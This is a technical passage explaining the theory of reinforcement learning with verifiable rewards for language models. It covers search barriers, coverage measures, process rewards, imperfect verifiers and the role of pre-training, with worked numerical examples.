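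If the base model does no better than random text on some fraction of prompts, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with response length for any target error below that fraction. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. A real base model rarely does as badly as random text, because it has learned grammar and common phrases. The number of queries a hard prompt needs then depends on its α, which can be far above k^(−N) and still too small for sampling to find a correct response.

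On a single prompt with one correct response, the likelihood quantile and the coverage coefficient measure nearly the same thing. When β is small, the coefficient is about 1/α. Across many prompts, they can differ enormously. In the example above, the coefficient is about 10^12 for small enough β, even for a developer who would accept an error of 1%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu object that the coefficient of Foster and colleagues does not depend on the final likelihood one wants. They are right that it does not depend on the target ε, but it does depend indirectly on a desired likelihood, because a larger β lowers the probability that the optimal policy gives to correct responses. However, β applies to all prompts alike, so a developer cannot use it to give up on only the hardest 1%.

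The coverage coefficient has the advantage of applying to graded rewards and to many acceptable responses, whereas the theorems about the likelihood quantile require a single correct response and an exact 0-or-1 reward.

### Why other algorithms face the same barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove lower bounds showing that, in the worst case, no learner with access to the base model and a reward for finished responses can avoid the barrier. In their hard problems, the base model's likelihood quantile is α for errors above some threshold and k^(−N) below it. A learner needs at least about 1/(γ²·Q(ε)) reward queries and 1/(γ²ε) prompts if it may score several responses per prompt, and at least about 1/(γ²ε·Q(ε)) queries if it scores only one. Up to logarithmic factors and slight changes in ε, these bounds match the numbers of queries and prompts that the two algorithms above use.

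The factor 1/Q(ε) comes from the search for a correct response. Suppose a base model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand candidate responses and only one is correct. A reward of zero rules out only the response just tried, so no algorithm can do better than trying the candidates one by one. The factor 1/γ² reflects how many such searches a problem can require. Because w* has length 1, it can have a component of size γ in each of 1/γ² perpendicular directions. A problem with γ = 0.1 can therefore contain 100 kinds of prompt with mutually perpendicular features, and solving one kind doesn't help with the others.

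The theorem fixes the base model and the features before the learner is chosen, so the bound holds even for a learner with full access to both. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues, by contrast, depends on hiding the response probabilities. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu add that the queries may go to a learned reward model instead of the true reward. Other work shows that the amount of data needed to learn such a model grows only polynomially with N. Training the policy may still require exponentially many queries to that model, so computation can be the barrier even when human feedback is plentiful.

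The lower bounds apply only when the margin γ is smaller than 1/N. At γ = 0.1 they cover only responses of fewer than ten tokens, and for 500-token responses they cover only margins below 0.002. They also describe the worst case for transfer between prompts. The likelihood quantile, like the coverage coefficient, does not account for features that easy and hard prompts share. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no pre-training method avoids the barrier in general without enough labelled examples to reach the target error directly, but that rewarding each correct step can remove the exponential dependence on N.

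The upper bounds also depend on the fixed features, which make the loss on each correct response convex. The proof uses this convexity to bound the number of mistakes. When a deep network trains all its layers, the loss is no longer convex and every update changes the features of every prompt. Two problems that looked unrelated at the start may come to share features, which would reduce the number of searches, or an update may damage features needed for another prompt. The theorems give rates for the last layer of a model and do not predict which effect dominates in a full network.

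### Running out of tokens

The chance of success also depends on how long a response may be. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write T for the number of tokens the base model generates before it first reaches a correct solution and H for the maximum length. They define the *relative budget* as

ξ = H / (average of T).

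Their reward is H − T + 1 if the model solves the problem in time and zero otherwise, so earlier solutions earn more. They assume that T has a finite mean and a standard deviation comparable to that mean, and that the chance of a very early solution shrinks no faster than a power of the time allowed. When ξ is near 1, they also assume that neither success nor failure is rare and that successful solution times still vary.

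Their main theorem bounds how far an algorithm from earlier work by Setlur and colleagues falls short of the best policy near the base model. With n sampled responses, the shortfall is at most on the order of H/(c·n), up to logarithmic factors, where c is the chance that a response from the base model earns a reward well above the average. When ξ is near or above 1, c stays above a fixed constant. As ξ approaches zero, c shrinks in proportion to f(ξ), the chance of reaching a solution within a fraction ξ of the average time.

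For repeated updates, they also calculate how many responses are enough to guarantee an improvement when the limit on the size of each update stays the same. That number is roughly constant near ξ = 1, grows like f(ξ)^(−3/2) for small ξ, and grows like ξ for large ξ. With a generous limit, the model solves most problems early, so little reward is left to gain.

Their illustrative model assumes that a solution requires K insights, each of which arrives at random as the model writes. Take K = 3 and an average of 1,000 tokens. If every response uses its full allowance, the cost of a success is:

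| Maximum length | Responses that succeed | Tokens generated per success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36% | 27,800 |
| 500 | 19% | 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 58% | 1,700 |
| 2,000 | 94% | 2,100 |

In this model, a response that is very rare with a 100-token limit is common with a 1,000-token limit, and the longer limit requires much less computation per success. Counting only sampling queries would leave out the extra computation used at the 2,000-token limit.

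Wachi and colleagues tested the idea by training open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters using GRPO under different length limits. Accuracy rose sharply as ξ approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. These results are only suggestive support for the theory, because it does not cover GRPO and a tight limit can lower accuracy just by cutting off answers.

The assumption of a finite average excludes any problem on which the base model sometimes never reaches a solution, because such a response has infinite T and makes the average infinite. The theory therefore describes models that would reach a solution if given more tokens, whereas many real failures come from a wrong idea that more tokens would not fix. Wachi and colleagues also leave open the usual case in which every correct response earns the same reward.

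### Correct answers from wrong steps

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that a rewarded response is correct at every token. Real verifiers often check only the final answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) examines when a model trained this way still learns the right steps.

Their model has a fixed set of skills. At each of S steps it chooses one skill, which determines the next token. Training uses only responses that pass the verifier and changes only how often the model chooses each skill at each step. They justify the fixed skills with the same kind of evidence about fine-tuning that Foster and colleagues cite for their linear model.

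For each skill and step, they define the *task-advantage ratio* as the chance that the final answer passes if the model uses that skill at that step, divided by the chance that it passes if the model uses any other skill. They prove that the average update raises the skill's score if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. The change is proportional to the skill's frequency among successful responses minus its frequency among all responses.

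Suppose the correct skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + a, every other skill has a ratio below 1, and this remains true for all policies that choose the correct skills at least as often as the base model does. Then the number of updates needed to reach a success probability of 1 − ε is at most about

(1 + 1/a) · S² · log(S/b) / b²,

where b is the smaller of ε and the base model's lowest probability of choosing the correct skill at any step. Doubling the number of steps thus roughly quadruples the number of updates.

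The condition holds if each wrong skill multiplies the chance of passing by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, the ratio for a correct skill is 2, however long the reasoning is. But the bound covers only the number of updates, not the sampling needed to find successful responses. If the base model chooses the correct skill half the time at each step, a response passes with probability 0.75^S, which is about one in 315 for 20 steps and one in three trillion for 100 steps. So even though learning may take few updates, the first one can require a number of samples that is exponential in the number of steps.

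Learning can also be slow when the model often succeeds. Barzilai and colleagues consider *parity* problems, in which the model must multiply a hidden subset of d numbers, each 1 or −1. At each step it decides whether to include the next number. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a base model that chooses at random succeeds on about half its attempts, and GRPO groups rarely lack a correct answer. But a correct decision improves the result only if all the others are also correct. The chance of success after a correct decision is therefore only 1 + 1/2^(d−1) times the chance after a wrong one, a relative increase of about two parts in a million for d = 20. Barzilai and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where a wrong step usually lowers the chance of success.

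#### A base model on the wrong side of one third

In another example, training settles on the wrong method. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts 1, 1 after either prompt and 2, 2 only after a prompt of 1. Writing 1, 1 is therefore always right, while writing 2, 2 is right half the time.

Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it passes with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If it writes 2 first, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2, because the prompt must be 1 and the second digit must be 2. Writing 1 first is therefore more likely to pass only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training reaches 100% accuracy from any initial p above 1/3 and gets stuck at 50% from any initial p below 1/3.

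A base model with p = 0.30 starts with 33.5% accuracy and ends at 50%, while one with p = 0.34 starts slightly lower, at 33.3%, and ends at 100%. The fully correct response is easy to find, since the first model writes it 9% of the time, but the update reinforces whatever currently succeeds most often.

The calculation pools successes from all prompts, and successes on prompts of 2 are rare. A learner that kept sampling on each prompt until it succeeded would get half its examples from prompts of 2, where only the sequence 1, 1 passes. The share of 1s among its examples would then exceed p for every p between 0 and 1, so training would move towards the right method. At p = 0.30, this takes about 11 draws for each prompt of 2. Drawing more samples on hard prompts can therefore change what the model learns as well as how fast.

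### Keeping rare lines of reasoning

A base model may already contain a method that solves unusual problems but that it rarely uses. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* that policy gradient can eliminate such a method. They represent reasoning as a path through a tree, where the base model takes some steps readily and others with very low probability. A path is *hard* if it includes at least one of these improbable steps.

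One example is comparing numbers. Reading digits from left to right settles many comparisons, but a question such as whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0 requires calculation. If the model rarely calculates, calculation is a hard path, and it is the only path that answers the question. The theory assumes that a path's chance of being correct on a random question is proportional to how often the base model takes it.

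Bu and colleagues show that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty eventually reduce the probability of every hard path below any chosen level. At each fork, the common step leads to a reward more often and therefore has the larger advantage. Each update makes the common step more likely relative to the rare one, so the next update favors it even more. The theorem assumes exact average gradients, so sampling error does not cause the decline.

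This result depends on the policy receiving only the type of question, not the particular numbers in it. Under that restriction, always taking the most common path gives the highest single-attempt accuracy, so dropping the other paths is right for the stated objective. A real model receives the whole question and could learn when to calculate. Bu and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to large models.

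With finite groups, chance adds to the problem. Suppose half of all responses to a prompt are correct, and 1% of all responses use a rare correct method. A formula from Plyusov and colleagues gives the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the model, but has no example of the rare method. This probability is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and below 1% for groups of 512. The risk is greatest at intermediate sizes, which developers commonly use, because small groups often provide no signal and very large ones usually include the rare method.

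Bu and colleagues analyse two ways to preserve hard paths. One is to skip questions that the model already answers reliably. Their theoretical version discards any sampled path whose probability is above roughly 1/M, where M is the number of likely next steps at a fork. Training then gives every valid hard path a probability of nearly 1/M. For M = 10, about 32 attempts are enough to solve any question of the trained type with 95% probability. The other way is a KL penalty, which also protects the model's ability on other tasks. Retaining rare methods requires a large penalty coefficient β, which also limits how far training can amplify them.

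Both have a cost in accuracy on single attempts, as a small simulation by Bu and colleagues shows. The common path in it was correct on 73% of questions:

| Method | Common valid path | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Skipping easy cases | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

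From these figures, a single attempt succeeds about 69% of the time after REINFORCE and about 38% after training that skips easy cases. The model trained without easy cases does better only on questions that need a hard path.

Plyusov and colleagues propose a milder change that multiplies a group's advantages by a power of its failure rate, so that groups with many correct answers count for less. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using groups of eight answers. With this change, the model solved an average of 70.3% of mathematics problems within 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% with ordinary GRPO.

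## Exploring and scoring one step at a time

A response is made of many separate choices, and an outcome reward is given only if all of them are right. Suppose a response has H = 20 tokens, each token has two options that the base model picks with equal probability, and only one sequence is correct. The base model then writes the correct response once in 2^20 draws on average, or about once in a million. If the learner could check each token as it was drawn, it would need two draws on average to find the first correct token. It could keep that token and move on to the next, finishing after about 40 single-token draws. The expected number of draws is then a sum of 20 twos instead of their product. For 100 tokens, checking each one reduces the expected number from about 10^30 full-response draws to 200 single-token draws.

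Foster and colleagues measure the difficulty of single steps by *token-level coverage*, the largest value of

π_opt(a | text so far) / π_base(a | text so far)

over all prompts, all partial responses and all next tokens a. In the example it is at most 2, because the base model gives every token probability 1/2. The coverage coefficient for whole responses is close to 2^20 when β is small.

Token-level coverage can exceed the whole-response coefficient, because its maximum includes partial responses that the optimal policy hardly ever writes. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the base model starts with one of two tokens, each equally likely. After one of them it completes the response correctly half the time, and after the other only once in a million. About a quarter of responses are correct, so the whole-response coefficient is about 4. But even after the worse first token, the optimal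 policy for small β nearly always picks the rare correct completion, so token-level coverage is about a million. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) state in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that token-level coverage never exceeds the whole-response coefficient, which is true only if the maximum leaves out such partial responses.

Searching step by step requires some way to judge an unfinished response. The ideal judge is the *value function* V, which for a partial response is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might complete it. The optimal policy's next-token probabilities follow directly from it:

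π_opt(a | text so far) is proportional to π_base(a | text so far) · V(text so far, a).

With an exact V, the learner could sample from the optimal policy one token at a time, using computation of about H times the token-level coverage. But computing V is usually as hard as the original search. In the 20-token example, after a correct first token, the base model completes the response correctly once in 2^19 attempts, so the learner needs about half a million completions to find out that this token is better than the other. It therefore needs another source of information, such as the features of partial responses or a reward for each step.

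### Outcome rewards with resets

*MultiTurnSpannerSampling*, the second algorithm of Foster and colleagues, uses only outcome rewards. SpannerSampling requests scores only for unfamiliar responses, and the new algorithm extends this idea to partial responses. It requires *reset access*, the ability to go back to an earlier partial response and continue it differently. This is easy for a language model, which only needs the saved text as input. A sampling query now returns a single next token for a given text.

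The algorithm learns a separate list of weights for each token position, working backward from the last to the first. For each position, it collects partial responses whose features differ enough to determine the weights. Because it works backward, it already has a policy for all later positions, so the score of a finished response reflects the token at the current position rather than poor choices after it.

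Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy whose KL-regularised objective is within ε of the best possible. It bounds two costs:

- The number of feedback queries is polynomial in d, H, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ), where d is the number of features at each position and B limits the length of the weight vectors.
- The number of single-token sampling queries is polynomial in the token-level coverage and the number of feedback queries.

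Neither bound depends on whole-response coverage. Foster and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept because its polynomials are much larger than those of SpannerSampling, which are already too large to be practical.

The bounds do not depend on the size of the vocabulary, so a step can also be a longer piece of text, such as a lemma in a proof. Longer steps mean fewer stages but a harder search in each. If each step in the 20-token example contains four tokens, coverage per step is 16, and finding all five steps takes about 80 draws.

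#### What the features have to contain

The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is itself an *autoregressive linear softmax policy*. At each position h there must be weights θ_h for which the optimal probability of the next token a is proportional to

π_base(a | text so far) · exp(⟨θ_h, φ_h(text so far, a)⟩/β).

A reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee that the optimal policy has the required form. Suppose a response has two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model chooses both uniformly at random. The features of the first token are always zero. The second token has one feature, which is 1 if both tokens are 1 and zero otherwise. The reward equals this feature, so it is linear. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes 1 first with probability 0.9999, because only that choice can lead to a reward. A policy of the required form must leave the first token at 50–50, because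 the weights have no effect when the features are zero.

In general, the right score for a token depends on the rewards it makes possible later. The score combines those rewards by taking the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and the result may not be linear in the features even when each reward is. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by reweighting whole responses, but the computation it needs then depends on whole-response coverage.

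Foster and colleagues consider the assumption fairly minimal, since it only requires the optimal policy to have the same form as the policies being trained. But this means the features must already encode how promising each partial response is, so the learner only has to find the weights. In the 20-token example, a weighted sum of the first token's features has to reflect that token's chance of leading to a reward 19 tokens later.

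This assumption matters more than the resets. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that outcome rewards can require exponentially many queries even when the learner can submit any response, including new continuations of an old one. Their result is compatible with Theorem 5.1 because their margin condition restricts the features only along correct responses, while the theorem requires the optimal policy to have the linear form after every partial response.

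### A reward for every correct step

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse *process rewards*, which make the search easier without such strong demands on the features. They keep their linear autoregressive model, with N tokens per response, k tokens in the vocabulary, a margin of γ and one correct response per prompt. The learner may now submit a partial response, which earns 1 if every token so far matches the correct response and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

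1. Draw a complete response from the current policy and check it. If it is correct, use it for the update.
2. If it is wrong, start an empty response. Draw a candidate for the first token, with equal chance from the base model or from all k tokens at random, and check it. Repeat until a candidate passes or m candidates have failed.
3. Keep the last candidate and search for the next token in the same way, until the response has N tokens.
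4. Update the policy to raise the log-probability of each token that passed.

The limit m has to be large enough that all N searches are reasonably likely to succeed. For N = 20 and k = 10, the theorem sets it to at most 80. Even if the base model never suggests the right token, a random candidate is right at least one time in 20. A search at one position then fails with probability at most 1.7%, and all 20 succeed with probability at least 72%.

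The learner makes about 1/γ² mistakes, as it does with outcome rewards. Each mistake now leads to N short searches instead of one long one. Ignoring logarithms, the number of reward queries needed to reach an error of ε is at most about

(N·k + 1/ε) / γ²,

compared with (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² for outcome rewards in the worst case. With N = 20, k = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, these come to 30,000 and 10^22. About 20,000 of the 30,000 queries check single candidate tokens after mistakes, and the other 10,000 check complete responses from the current policy.

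A good base model reduces the number further. In place of k, the full bound uses the smaller of k and 1/α, where α is the *token-level likelihood quantile*. To compute it, one takes the base model's lowest probability for any correct token in each response, given the correct text before it. The quantile is the level that this lowest probability exceeds on all but a fraction of about ε of prompts. It is never smaller than the likelihood quantile for whole responses. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the bounds are:

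| Response | Base model | Outcome rewards | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 20, k = 10 | no better than random | 10^22 | 30,000 |
| N = 20, k = 10 | probability 1/2 for each correct token | 10^8 | 14,000 |
| N = 500, k = 100,000 | no better than random | 10^2502 | 5 billion |
| N = 500, k = 100,000 | probability 1/2 for each correct token | 3 × 10^152 | 110,000 |

The figures for outcome rewards are upper bounds, and the matching lower bound applies only when γ is below 1/N. For N = 20, γ = 0.04 meets this condition. With k = 10 and a small enough target error, outcome rewards can then require about 6 × 10^22 queries in the worst case, while process rewards need at most about 190,000 for ε = 0.01. The gap is therefore not just a result of loose analysis.

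Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the two kinds of reward in a small experiment with responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. They trained a linear base model on correct responses to prompts clustered around 32 points. For four of these points, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^-12. They then trained the model with ordinary policy gradient, without the token-by-token search, for 4,000 steps of 1,024 responses. With outcome rewards, the average probability of success on those four points stayed at about zero and the test error levelled off. The learner would have drawn only about half a million responses for the four points over the whole run, so it had almost no chance of a success there at the initial probabilities. With process rewards, the probability of success and the test error both kept improving. This improvement without the search suggests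 that much of the benefit comes from the rewards themselves. However, the experiment used perfect process rewards, which are seldom available.

### Where step-by-step rewards come from

The theorem assumes that a partial response has only one correct form, but most real questions allow many. A person or a program then has to judge whether a step can still lead to a correct answer. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not get any closer to a proof.

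A survey by Yang and colleagues describes the main sources of such judgements. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label every step of many mathematical solutions to produce the PRM800K dataset. Later groups replaced the annotators with *rollouts*, in which a model completes a partial solution many times and the share of correct final answers serves as the label. According to the survey, Zhang and colleagues found that labels from rollouts are often worse than human ones and proposed combining the two.

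Rollouts turn outcome rewards into process rewards, but the model still has to search for a correct answer. In the 20-token example, it takes about half a million rollouts to get one success from a correct first token, and about two from a correct nineteenth. Rollouts provide useful labels with little compute only where the model can already finish the problem reasonably often.

### Learning step rewards from whole-response scores

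Another possibility is to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the observed score of the whole response. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this works with a moderate amount of data. They describe a task as a series of *states*, in each of which the learner takes an action that leads to the next state. Given n scored sequences, the fitted function predicts any policy's average reward to within about

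H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a state and takes an action there, and how often the policy that collected the data does so. Reaching an error of ε takes about H³·C·log(|R|/δ)/ε² scored sequences. The cost of having only total scores is therefore at most polynomial in H.

A function can fit the totals and still be wrong at single steps, because its errors can cancel. For example, it could make the first half of every sequence look too good and the second half too bad by the same amount. Jia and colleagues show that such errors also cancel under other policies, because what follows a state does not depend on how the learner reached it. If the errors before a commonly visited state varied from one history to another, a single set of continuations could not cancel them all, and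 the function would fit the totals poorly. The error before each such state must therefore be nearly constant, as must the error after it, and the two must nearly cancel. The total error then stays small for any policy that visits mostly such states, even if the errors at single steps are large.

The argument is much weaker for language models, because the state is normally the whole text so far. Two different partial responses never lead to the same state, and the last state contains the entire response. Jia and colleagues note that C then essentially becomes coverage of whole responses, which is 2^20 in the 20-token example. Their bound is much better where different histories can lead to the same state, as in robotics.

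The theorem also does not remove the computational barrier. It assumes data that already cover the states a good policy visits, and those data must first be generated. If the true reward arrives only at the end, a function that gives zero for the first 19 steps and the outcome for the last one fits perfectly but does not help choose the first token. The lower bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu still applies, since it covers queries to a learned reward model.

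Jia and colleagues prove a more useful result about *advantages*. The advantage of a step is the average reward after taking it minus the average reward before choosing it, when some fixed policy μ generates the rest. Using these advantages as process rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever μ one chooses, because any policy's average reward equals μ's plus the sum of advantages it collects on average. They also show that without subtracting the earlier average, a worse policy can look best, because the same prospect of success is rewarded repeatedly.

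Any μ gives valid rewards, but advantages are much easier to measure with some choices of μ than with others. If μ is the base model in the 20-token example, the advantage of the correct first token is about one in a million. If μ chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step, that advantage is 0.0135, which a few thousand rollouts can detect. Process rewards estimated this way are therefore most helpful for a model that already does fairly well.

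### When the judge makes mistakes

A learned verifier that predicts V will have some error, and long responses can magnify it. Rohatgi and colleagues study this problem for sampling from a fixed base model with a fixed verifier. They start with the obvious method, which chooses each token according to the base model's probability times the verifier's estimate.

In one of the paper's examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. In the correct distribution, *a* and *b* are equally likely. Suppose the verifier overrates by 10% every partial string that ends in *a*. The method then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters this is hardly noticeable, because the number of *a*'s normally varies by about 5. In a string of 10,000 letters, the average number of *a*'s is 5,238 instead of 5,000 and the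 normal variation is only about 50, so the distribution of outputs has almost no overlap with the correct one.

In a second example, the verifier is accurate but one step late, so its estimate doesn't reflect the newest token. The estimate therefore can't help choose that token, and the method just reproduces the base model. One token later, the estimate would show whether the choice was good, but a method that only moves forward cannot use this information.

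#### Backtracking

*VGB*, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can also delete its last token. At each step it does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with these weights:

- adding token a: π_base(a | text so far) times the verifier's estimate for the extended text;
- deleting the last token: the verifier's estimate for the current text.

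The walk moves to an overrated partial response more often, but the same overestimate makes it more likely to back out. This correction is exact for complete responses. Partial and complete responses form a tree in which each link's weight is the base probability of the longer text times the verifier's estimate for it. At each step, the walk follows a link with probability proportional to its weight. Over a long time, it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A complete response has only one link, back to the partial response it extends. If the final reward is known exactly, the weight of that link is π_base(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which is the optimal policy's probability up to a constant. Mistakes about partial responses therefore slow the walk down but do not change how often it visits one complete response relative to another. Sinclair and Jerrum used the same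 principle in 1989 to sample solutions to counting problems.

If the verifier is always within a factor of 1 + e of the true value, the expected cost of a nearly correct sample is about

H³ · (1 + e)^5

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. When there are too many possible next steps to list, each move costs a further factor of about the token-level coverage. For H = 20 and a verifier that may be wrong by a factor of two, the formula gives 256,000, which is not much better than a million draws from the base model. For H = 100 it gives 32 million, compared with 10^30. Rohatgi and colleagues say that a simple change would reduce H³ to H².

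Learned verifiers rarely keep their error within a limit on every partial response. A second theorem requires the verifier to be accurate only on average over the optimal policy's responses, and does not require exact final rewards. Its guarantee is weaker, ensuring only that the output gives most good responses a probability not too far below the optimal policy's. The number of steps is of order H^5·(1 + e)^6/δ^4, where δ is the fraction of good responses the output may miss. With H = 20, e = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is 2 × 10^12. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the dependence on H.

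They also prove that a verifier's average accuracy over the base model's responses is not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. The usual approach, training the verifier on the base model's rollouts, mainly ensures average accuracy, so the verifier may be least reliable on the rare good responses that the search is supposed to find.

Errors do not accumulate with response length when the verifier's estimates are the exact values for some other reward. In that case, the forward-only method produces the optimal policy for that reward. The estimates of a verifier trained by regression on separate partial responses may not be consistent in this way.

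Small-scale experiments support the basic idea. In one, Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, write test cases for a Python function. Measured against the correct distribution, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with the forward-only method. The two methods did about equally well on the types and variety of test cases. The practical version of VGB stops as soon as it completes a response, which can bias the result, and the improvements mostly required extra computation. A training loop could use such a sampler to find responses worth reinforcing, but the theorems do not cover the subsequent training or the resources needed to obtain the verifier.

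### Starting closer to the answer

Developers can also shorten the search by changing where it begins. If they have a written solution to the 20-token problem, they can give the model the first 19 tokens and let it find the last one, then give it the first 18, and so on back to the beginning. If the model retains what it learns, each stage adds only one unlearned token, which takes about two draws to find. Outcome rewards are enough because the model needs only that token to reach a reward. MultiTurnSpannerSampling also works backward from the last step, but it has no solution to start from, so it depends on informative features instead.

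A model can also be fine-tuned on a complete solution with ordinary supervised learning, which needs no search. Starting from partial solutions makes more sense when the written solution is a poor text to imitate, for instance because it leaves out reasoning the model needs.

A *curriculum*, which Yang and colleagues list among the methods of exploration, changes the order of the training problems. If a model takes each step correctly half the time, it solves a five-step problem about once in 32 attempts and a 20-step problem about once in a million. Suppose that practice on five-step problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%. It then solves 12% of the 20-step problems, so it receives frequent rewards as soon as it starts training on them. How much this helps depends on whether the long problems use the same kinds of step. If they also require a step that never occurs in the short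 ones, and the model takes that step once in a million attempts, it still needs about a million attempts to find it.

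## What pre-training has to supply

The amount of computation each method so far needs depends on how the base model spreads its probability over responses, which pre-training largely determines. Pre-training minimises *cross-entropy*, the average of −log π(y) over texts y from the corpus, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to the text. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence of the model from the corpus plus a constant that depends only on the corpus. A model with lower cross-entropy is not always a better starting point for training on feedback. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the difference between a model's average error and its rare large errors.

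### Average error and rare large errors

They treat the corpus as a distribution π_data over responses to prompts. The *coverage profile* of a base model is, for each number N,

Cov_N = the probability that π_data(y)/π_base(y) is at least N,

where the prompt and the response y both come from the corpus. It is the share of the corpus that the model underrates by a factor of N or more, so a small value is good. One hopeless prompt can make the coverage coefficient enormous, but the profile counts that prompt only in proportion to how often it occurs. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so many small shortfalls can produce the same value as a few huge ones.

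Suppose every prompt in the corpus has exactly one response. Model A gives it probability 1/4 on all prompts. Model B gives it probability 1 on 90% of prompts and 4^-10, or about one in a million, on the rest. Both have a cross-entropy of log 4. In *best-of-N* sampling, a system draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If only the corpus response is correct, the two models compare as follows:

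| Draws N | Cov_N, model A | Cov_N, model B | Failures of best-of-N, model A | Failures of best-of-N, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 10% | 56% | 10% |
| 16 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2,000,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

Model B is better for a user who wants one answer, but model A is a better starting point for training on feedback. With model A, a few samples are enough to get a success on every prompt, whereas model B would need about a million samples on each of its hard prompts.

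Chen and colleagues prove that the profile controls how well best-of-N does in general. Their result uses the base model's coverage of any policy that does well on the task, instead of its coverage of the corpus. For rewards between 0 and 1, if Cov_M is at most 1/2, then 2M·log(1/ε) draws bring the average reward to within Cov_M + ε of that policy's average. For model A and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 37 draws, though 16 are nearly enough.

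Conversely, for any base model and any such policy, there is a reward function on which N draws from the base model fall short of the policy by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof gives reward 1 only to responses that the policy is at least 2N times as likely to produce as the base model is. The base model's total probability for these responses is at most 1/(2N) of the policy's, so N draws include one at most half as often as the policy produces one. A real verifier would usually accept other solutions too, so N draws can still succeed when the base model covers one particular policy poorly. Chen and colleagues point out that when only the final answer matters, covering the answers is enough, whatever reasoning leads to them.

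The base model's coverage of the corpus helps with a task only if the corpus contains good responses to that task. If 10% of the corpus responses to a prompt are correct, and the base model assigns a fraction ε of the corpus responses probabilities that are too low by a factor of N/10 or more, the loss from best-of-N can be about 10ε. If none of the corpus responses are correct, the theory gives no guarantee about best-of-N's performance.

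### Why next-token training improves coverage

The coverage profile Cov_N is at most KL/(log N − 1), where KL is the KL divergence, but this bound is useless for long responses. A model with an average divergence of only 0.01 per token has a divergence of 5 on responses of 500 tokens, and the bound then guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10% only if N is at least about 10^22. Better training doesn't remove the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues give an example with a single adjustable weight. In it, any method that outputs a model from the class after n examples of H tokens has at least a 1/4 probability of outputting one with a divergence of at least H/(4n).

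Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose a certain response makes up one in 1,000 examples in a corpus, and a model learns by matching the frequencies in a random sample of 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the response, in which case the model gives it probability zero. This makes the divergence infinite but leaves only 0.1% of the corpus uncovered.

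The main theorem extends this to general classes of models. It concerns the model that gives the n training examples the highest total log-probability, and assumes that some model in the class matches the corpus distribution exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants,

Cov_N ≤ (fine complexity)/(n · log N) + (coarse complexity + log(1/δ))/n.

Both complexities are logarithms of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class. The fine complexity requires the log-probabilities of responses to be accurate to within a small error, while the coarse one allows an error proportional to log N. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second, which accounts for responses that the training data happened to miss, may not shrink until N is extremely large.

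The proof works because the logarithm heavily penalises neglected responses. Suppose a model gives the responses in 1% of the corpus probabilities at least 1,000 times too low. Among 100,000 training examples, about 1,000 then each add at least log 1,000 = 6.9 to its loss compared with the true distribution, or 6,900 in total. Training would select this model only if it offset this by fitting the other examples better than the true distribution does, which can happen only by luck. Even the luckiest of e^1,000 candidate models gains only about 2,000, so training selects a different one. The proof needs only the minimum loss of 6.9 per neglected example, whereas cross-entropy counts the full loss, which for a long response can be proportional to its length.

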